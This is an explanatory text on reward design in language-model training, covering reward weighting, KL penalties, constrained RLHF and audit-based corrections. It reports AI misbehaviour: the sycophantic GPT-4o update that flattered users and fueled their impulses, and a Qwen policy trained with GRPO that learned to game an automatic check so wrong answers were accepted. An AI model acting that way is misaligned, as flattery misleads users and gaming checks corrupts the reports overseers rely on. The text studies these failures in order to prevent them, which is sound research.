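### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

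OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that increased sycophancy. The company often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one updated model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new reward probably also encouraged sycophancy directly, because users' ratings can favor agreeable answers.

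An invented example shows how small changes can add up in this way. Suppose a model can answer a question plainly or with flattery, and does each half the time before reinforcement learning. The main reward signal takes 1 point off for flattery, and each of three new signals adds 0.4 points for it. With a KL penalty of β = 0.2, the ideal policies are:

| New signals | Net reward for flattery | Flattering answers |
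|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 1% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 5% |
| 2 | −0.2 | 27% |
| 3 | +0.2 | 73% |

The rewards are added together, but their combined effect on behavior is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Each signal alone raises the share of flattering answers by 4 percentage points, which a test could easily miss. Adding the third signal to the other two raises it by 46 points.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It does not give the weights of its signals or results with individual changes removed, so the claim that the changes interacted rests on OpenAI's judgment rather than a published experiment.

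Testing the changes separately was only part of the problem, because OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before release. The model did well on standard evaluations of behavior, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But the A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that training now rewarded, so they had the same bias as the training. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

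Afterward, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also decided that behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when A/B tests look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional trial phase for some users. These changes mostly concern testing, and OpenAI did not say it would stop using the ratings as a reward.

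### Weighted sums of rewards

The usual way to combine reward signals is to weight each one and add them up. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes an agent trained this way, with points added for correctness and for grounding answers in evidence, and points taken off for cost and redundancy. A wrong answer could still earn the points for good behavior, which are often easier to earn than the one for being correct. Suppose correctness is worth 1 point and grounding 0.3. Learning to cite evidence every time then earns as much as raising accuracy by 30 percentage points. Rewarding grounding only when the answer is correct would stop wrong answers from earning those points, but the agent would then get no credit for partial progress on hard tasks.

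Giving a reward component more weight doesn't always raise its score either. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models to write process models, which are structured descriptions of workflows. When syntax had 60% of the reward's weight, the syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another set of weights. The model had shifted from mostly following the syntax rules to mostly breaking them. The researchers suggest that when one component dominates, training compares responses almost entirely on that component, and if the responses are already similar on it, the comparison provides too little information to guide training. The weights did not steer a Llama model at all and partly steered a Qwen model, so developers cannot assume that a set of weights will transfer to another model.

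Developers can also adjust the weights during training. The method in *JudgePanel* (2026) sets a target for each reward component and regularly compares it with the component's current average. Components far below their targets get more weight and those near their targets get less, within limits that stop any component from dominating or disappearing. This worked better than fixed weights for training a small model to judge responses.

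### Reward scale and β

Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, because the ideal policy under a KL penalty depends only on reward/β. In the earlier example with a plain answer, a better answer and an overrated hack, doubling all the rewards at β = 4 raises the hack's probability from 3% to 9%, just as halving β would.

A correction for one bias usually changes how widely the rewards spread, so it can change the strength of the KL penalty relative to the rewards. Suppose length and quality are uncorrelated, and the reward model gives 1 point per standard deviation of length and 0.75 per standard deviation of quality. The rewards then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25. Removing the credit for length reduces this to 0.75.

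Many training programs divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation to keep training stable. In such a program, a β of 1 acts like a β of 1.25 on the original rewards before the correction, but like a β of 0.75 after it. Average quality then rises by 0.6 standard deviations without the correction and by 1.0 with it. The improvement comes from a weaker KL penalty, which also increases any small bias the developers left in place by about two-thirds.

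If the program does not divide the rewards, quality rises by 0.75 in both runs. But the policy's divergence from the reference policy falls from 0.78 to 0.28 nats, so the runs differ both in how far training moved the policy and in how much it rewarded length.

A correction can also widen the spread of rewards. Suppose the reward model gives 0.5 points per standard deviation of length and 1 point per standard deviation of confidence, and the two have a correlation of −0.6. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.81, because the two terms partly cancel. It rises to 1 when the developers remove the credit for length.

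Tests of ranking accuracy cannot detect a change in the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues recommend either reporting the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of responses before and after a correction, or rescaling the corrected reward to its original spread. If the program also divides rewards during training, developers need to report the spread of rewards during training too.

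### Exploration bonuses that a KL penalty cancels

A KL penalty favors responses the reference policy already writes. This can be a drawback when developers collect comparisons in rounds, training a policy on the current reward model and then asking raters to compare its new responses. If the best responses are rare under the reference policy, raters may never see one. Some researchers have therefore added an *exploration bonus*, an offset meant to favor responses the policy has rarely tried.

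Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that a common theoretical form of this bonus has no effect on the policy. In this form, the reward model minimizes

comparison loss − κ × highest achievable value of (average reward − β × KL),

where the comparison loss measures how badly the model predicts the raters' choices and κ sets the strength of the bonus. The idea is that the reward model should be optimistic about responses for which it has little data.

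The highest achievable value equals β × log Z, where Z is the number that makes the ideal policy's probabilities add up to 1. In the example with three responses, this value is 2.09 at β = 1. Adding 1 point to every reward raises it to 3.09 but leaves the differences between rewards unchanged. The comparison loss and the ideal policy depend only on those differences. The reward model can therefore increase the bonus without limit by raising every score equally, and the bonus does not favor one policy over another.

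With some other measures of divergence, the bonus does have an effect, but in the wrong direction, favoring responses that the reference policy already produces often.

Li and colleagues propose a bonus with an extra term that depends on the reference policy and cancels the pull of the penalty. In one version for the KL penalty, training lowers the policy's average probability for responses drawn from the reference policy. This effect is strongest for the most common responses, which leaves more probability for rare ones. They apply the bonus only to responses that lost their comparisons, so that it does not make preferred responses less likely.

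They tested three versions of the new bonus. In the chat experiments, a reward model took the place of human raters, and in mathematics, an automatic check decided which answers were correct. The first two columns give win rates against the starting model. The last gives the average share of problems on three mathematics tests for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct:

| | Mistral, chat | Llama 3 8B, chat | Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics |
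|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% | 56.9% |
| Bonus that the KL penalty cancels | 78.4% | 73.1% | – |
| New bonus | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% | 61.9–62.8% |

The gains were small in chat and larger in mathematics, where the researchers had trained only on problems that the original model failed to solve in two attempts. This fits the purpose of the bonus, since correct answers to those problems were rare under the reference policy. Earlier exploration methods had sometimes worked despite the proof because their implementations used approximations that departed from the theory.

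### When the safe limit for one reward depends on another

For a single reward model, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward rises, peaks and then falls as training raises the proxy reward. When several reward models are combined, each component has its own point beyond which raising it further does harm. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) were the first to study these points in combined rewards, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They found that correlation between the components significantly affects where the points lie.

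Suppose one component rewards examples and another rewards caveats. Each extra point of either adds 20 tokens to a response, and readers stop benefiting after 120 extra tokens. If training uses only the first component, it can safely rise by 6 points. If the second has already risen by 4 points, the first can safely rise by only 2. If developers measured each component's limit separately, those limits would be too high for the two together.

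Moskovitz and colleagues used *Lagrange multipliers*, which are weights that change during training to keep each component near its limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out a general version, in which some rewards have ordinary weights and others must meet a requirement. The policy maximizes

weighted sum of ordinary rewards + sum of (λ × each constrained reward) − β × KL,

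while the program adjusts each multiplier λ. For a reward that must reach a minimum, the adjustment is

new λ = old λ + step size × (minimum − current average),

with λ never allowed below 0. Suppose a safety score must average at least 0.8, λ is 1 and the step size is 0.5. If the current average is 0.6, λ rises to 1.1. If the average later reaches 0.9, each update lowers λ by 0.05.

When the goal is to stop at a limit instead of reaching a minimum, the multiplier must be able to turn negative, so that training lowers a score that has passed the limit. Moskovitz and colleagues used a smooth curve to keep their multipliers between −1 and 1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that this curve made the multipliers adjust too slowly, so they stayed high long after the policy had met its target. The 2025 paper instead uses a simple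 cutoff at −1 and 1.

Moskovitz and colleagues first had to find the limits by training policies without a KL penalty and checking the results against a gold reward model, which developers normally lack. They also proposed a way to search for the limits during a single run, but any such search needs some measure of true quality.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out another weakness of multipliers. The standard guarantee applies only to an average over training, and developers cannot average a large model's parameters to get a policy with that property, so the final policy may break the requirement even if the average does not. The paper instead proposes a penalty of fixed strength on the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its threshold, with no penalty below the threshold. With a strength of 5, a policy whose expected cost is 0.1 above the threshold loses 0.5 points. This limits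 how far the ideal policy can break the requirement but still allows a small violation.

A limit on sycophancy with its own multiplier could have helped in the GPT-4o case. As the new signals diluted the main reward, measured sycophancy would have risen, and the multiplier with it. But OpenAI would have needed a measure of sycophancy, which its release tests lacked.

### Varying an offset's strength

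To choose the strength of an offset, developers usually train several policies that differ only in that setting. If results stay good over a wide range, the offset will probably tolerate small errors in tuning. Li and colleagues, for example, found that performance was stable when their exploration bonus term was between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main loss. A larger bonus interfered with training, and a smaller one had no effect.

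The same test can show why a correction failed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend subtracting only a fraction of the estimated bias and measuring the true reward at several fractions. Suppose the policy's quality is 60 without a correction and 58 with the full one:

| Fraction of the bias removed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 60 | 61 | 62 | 61 | 58 |
| Second case | 60 | 59.5 | 59 | 58.5 | 58 |

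In the first case, the correction was well targeted but too strong, and applying half of it helps. In the second, applying any fraction of it doesn't help, which suggests that the correction removes credit that responses deserve. Developers would then need a different correction, such as one that depends on the prompt.

The result of this test holds only for the settings the developers kept fixed. The best length penalty at one β may be wrong at another, and if the program divides rewards by their standard deviation, changing the length penalty also changes the effective β. The test can also miss bias substitution if developers measure only the feature the offset targets.

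### Removing offsets and crossing them

Developers also run ablations, in which they remove one offset at a time from a finished training recipe. This shows what each offset contributes when all the others are present, which may differ from what it contributes alone. To see both, developers need to train with every combination of offsets, which means four settings for two offsets.

Suppose developers try a length penalty and a KL penalty, and score the resulting policies for quality:

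| | No length penalty | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 60 | 66 |
| KL penalty | 64 | 63 |

Starting from no offsets, the length penalty adds 6 points and the KL penalty adds 4. If their effects were independent, using both would give 70. The actual result is 63, so the interaction is

63 − 66 − 64 + 60 = −7.

Testing each offset alone would lead the developers to use both. Starting from the full recipe, removing only the length penalty would raise quality by 1 point, and removing only the KL penalty would raise it by 3. A developer who concluded that both were harmful and dropped them would end up at 60, the worst of the four results. Averages would also mislead the developers. Averaged over the two settings of the other offset, the length penalty adds 2.5 points and the KL penalty adds 0.5, which seems to favor using both, but the length penalty alone gives the best result.

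A KL penalty can also shorten answers, so the two offsets together may be too strong. The developers could test this by using both at half strength. If quality then exceeds 66, the offsets can work together at lower settings.

Xu and colleagues' results with a pessimistic reward model and a KL penalty are a real example of such a table. Their four win rates give an interaction of 36.0 − 40.2 − 40.8 + 7.2 = −37.8 percentage points. Most of it arises because either offset alone prevented the collapse that occurred without them, so little remained for the second to correct.

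Interactions are harder to measure than differences between two results because they combine four results, each with its own error. If each average in the invented table has a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard error of 2.1, and the interaction has one of 3.0. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the difference takes twice as many runs per setting. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of offsets. Five offsets can be combined in 32 ways, and testing them all with four random seeds each takes 128 runs. Testing only the model with no offsets, each offset alone and each pair reduces the 32 settings to 16, but this cannot reveal effects that need three offsets at once, as in the invented sycophancy example.

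### A checklist for bias corrections

None of these comparisons helps if developers measure the wrong thing. Lamparth and colleagues had proved that scores on audit data cannot distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, and they turned this result into a checklist for anyone who claims to have corrected a bias:

1. Test the responses of policies optimized with and without the correction. A short training run or best-of-n sampling is enough.
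2. Track features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report the scale of the rewards before and after the correction.
4. Repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families or training histories.

The first item matters because accuracy on a fixed set can hide large differences between policies. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, further training changed a reward model's accuracy by at most one point, yet people found the resulting policy useful 57.8% of the time, up from 50.9%. The judge of quality should also be independent of the reward, because a judge that uses the same criteria as the reward model will tend to reward the same hacks, much as users' ratings did in OpenAI's A/B tests.

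The second item would have mattered most for GPT-4o. Automated searches for biases can suggest more features to track, but developers still have to measure those features in the trained policy's responses.

One comparison trained the same starting policy with each of four reward models. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average score, and one that scored 73.6 produced the policy with the highest. The policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points and came from single runs, so this is weak evidence about any particular reward model. It does suggest that a high benchmark score on fixed responses is not enough to predict how a reward model will work with a given policy.

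When developers correct several biases, they should state whether they estimated the corrections together or one after another. Both methods give the same result for simple linear corrections to a fixed reward. The results can differ if one correction is a fitted curve, or if developers estimate the second correction from rewards that the first has already changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting both results in such cases.

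Following the whole checklist takes more resources than running a benchmark, and it requires a measure of true quality. A company that trains reward models but not policies may be unable to do it alone. The checklist therefore also includes a recommendation that benchmark developers test trained policies and publish results for each pairing of reward model and reference policy.

### Correcting a reward with audits

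Tests can reveal that a policy is exploiting an automatic check, but the check's labels cannot show which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues therefore add *audits*, which reveal whether individual accepted answers are correct. The audited answers come from the policy during training, whereas the audit data used to test reward models is fixed.

The simplest correction uses the audits to estimate the gradient of the probability of accepted errors, which is the direction in which a small change to the model makes those errors more likely. Training then follows the reward while also moving against this gradient. But correct answers and errors depend on the same parameters, so making errors rarer can also make correct answers rarer.

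Their method, *projected audit correction*, removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate:

correction = −λ × [h − (g · h/|g|²) × g],

where g is the gradient of the acceptance rate, h is the gradient of the accepted errors' probability and λ is the strength. Accepted answers are either correct or errors. If the correction lowers the probability of errors without affecting the acceptance rate, it must raise the probability of correct answers by the same amount.

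Suppose a model has only two parameters. The gradient is (2, 1) for correct answers and (2, −1) for accepted errors, so g is their sum, (4, 0). Following the reward alone raises both probabilities at a rate of 8. At different strengths, the rates of change are:

| | Correct answers | Accepted errors | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | +8 | +8 | +16 |
| Simple correction, λ = 3 | −1 | −7 | −8 |
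| Projected correction, λ = 3 | +11 | +5 | +16 |
| Projected correction, λ = 10 | +18 | −2 | +16 |

The projected correction protects correct answers at any strength, but errors fall only once λ exceeds 8. Below that, errors still grow, though more slowly than without the correction.

The guarantee requires several conditions. The check must accept every correct answer, and neither the check nor the mix of prompts may change during training. The audits must cover every accepted error that the policy can make, or at least enough of them that the correction still points away from the rest. The correction must also stay strong enough as the policy changes. If it does, the share q of accepted answers that are errors satisfies

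q after time t ≤ e^(−λκt) × initial q + D/(4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt)),

where D is the largest pressure toward errors from the reward and κ measures how effective the correction is. With an initial share of 50%, λκ = 1 and D = 0.2, the bound falls to about 7% by t = 3 and eventually to 5%. Doubling λ halves this final bound, provided D and κ stay the same.

Developers can audit a random sample of accepted answers and give each error they find more weight to account for the answers they did not check. If they audit a quarter of the accepted answers, each error counts four times. The estimate is then right on average, though noisier than one from a full audit. Auditing only a fixed subset is riskier. In a small simulation, errors remained common when the fixed subset contained few of them.

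Moya and colleagues tested the method on the digit-replacement task in which GRPO had taught a small Qwen model to exploit the check. They used the same starting model and averaged the results over five runs:

| | Correct | Accepted errors | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% | – |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0 |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 293 |
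| Projected correction, half audited | 93.9% | 5.2% | – |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 72 |

With only 72 audits, the correction reversed the growth in errors. Half coverage did slightly worse than quarter coverage, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

The researchers also tested the correction without the projection. With full auditing, this simple version ended at 98.4% correct, slightly higher than the projected version's 97.2%. The projection mainly made learning faster. After five rounds, the projected version was correct 85.0% of the time and the simple one 65.6%. In four of the five runs without the projection, the acceptance rate fell at first, as the theory predicts can happen. The two versions audited different numbers of answers, so the comparison does not show which is more efficient.

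This task makes the method look easier to use than it would be on other tasks. The audits were always right, and one kind of error, copying a misleading hint, was especially easy to learn. On harder tasks, auditors may miss subtle errors, and the policy may find new errors that are too rare to appear in a small random sample.

Audit-based correction is closer to a repair than the other offsets, because it adds information about what is correct. With full auditing and λ = 1, the simple correction is equivalent to rewarding only correct answers, so developers could use the audit labels directly as the reward. The results with partial auditing are more useful in practice, because they suggest that a modest number of reliable labels can correct a much larger number of unreliable ones.
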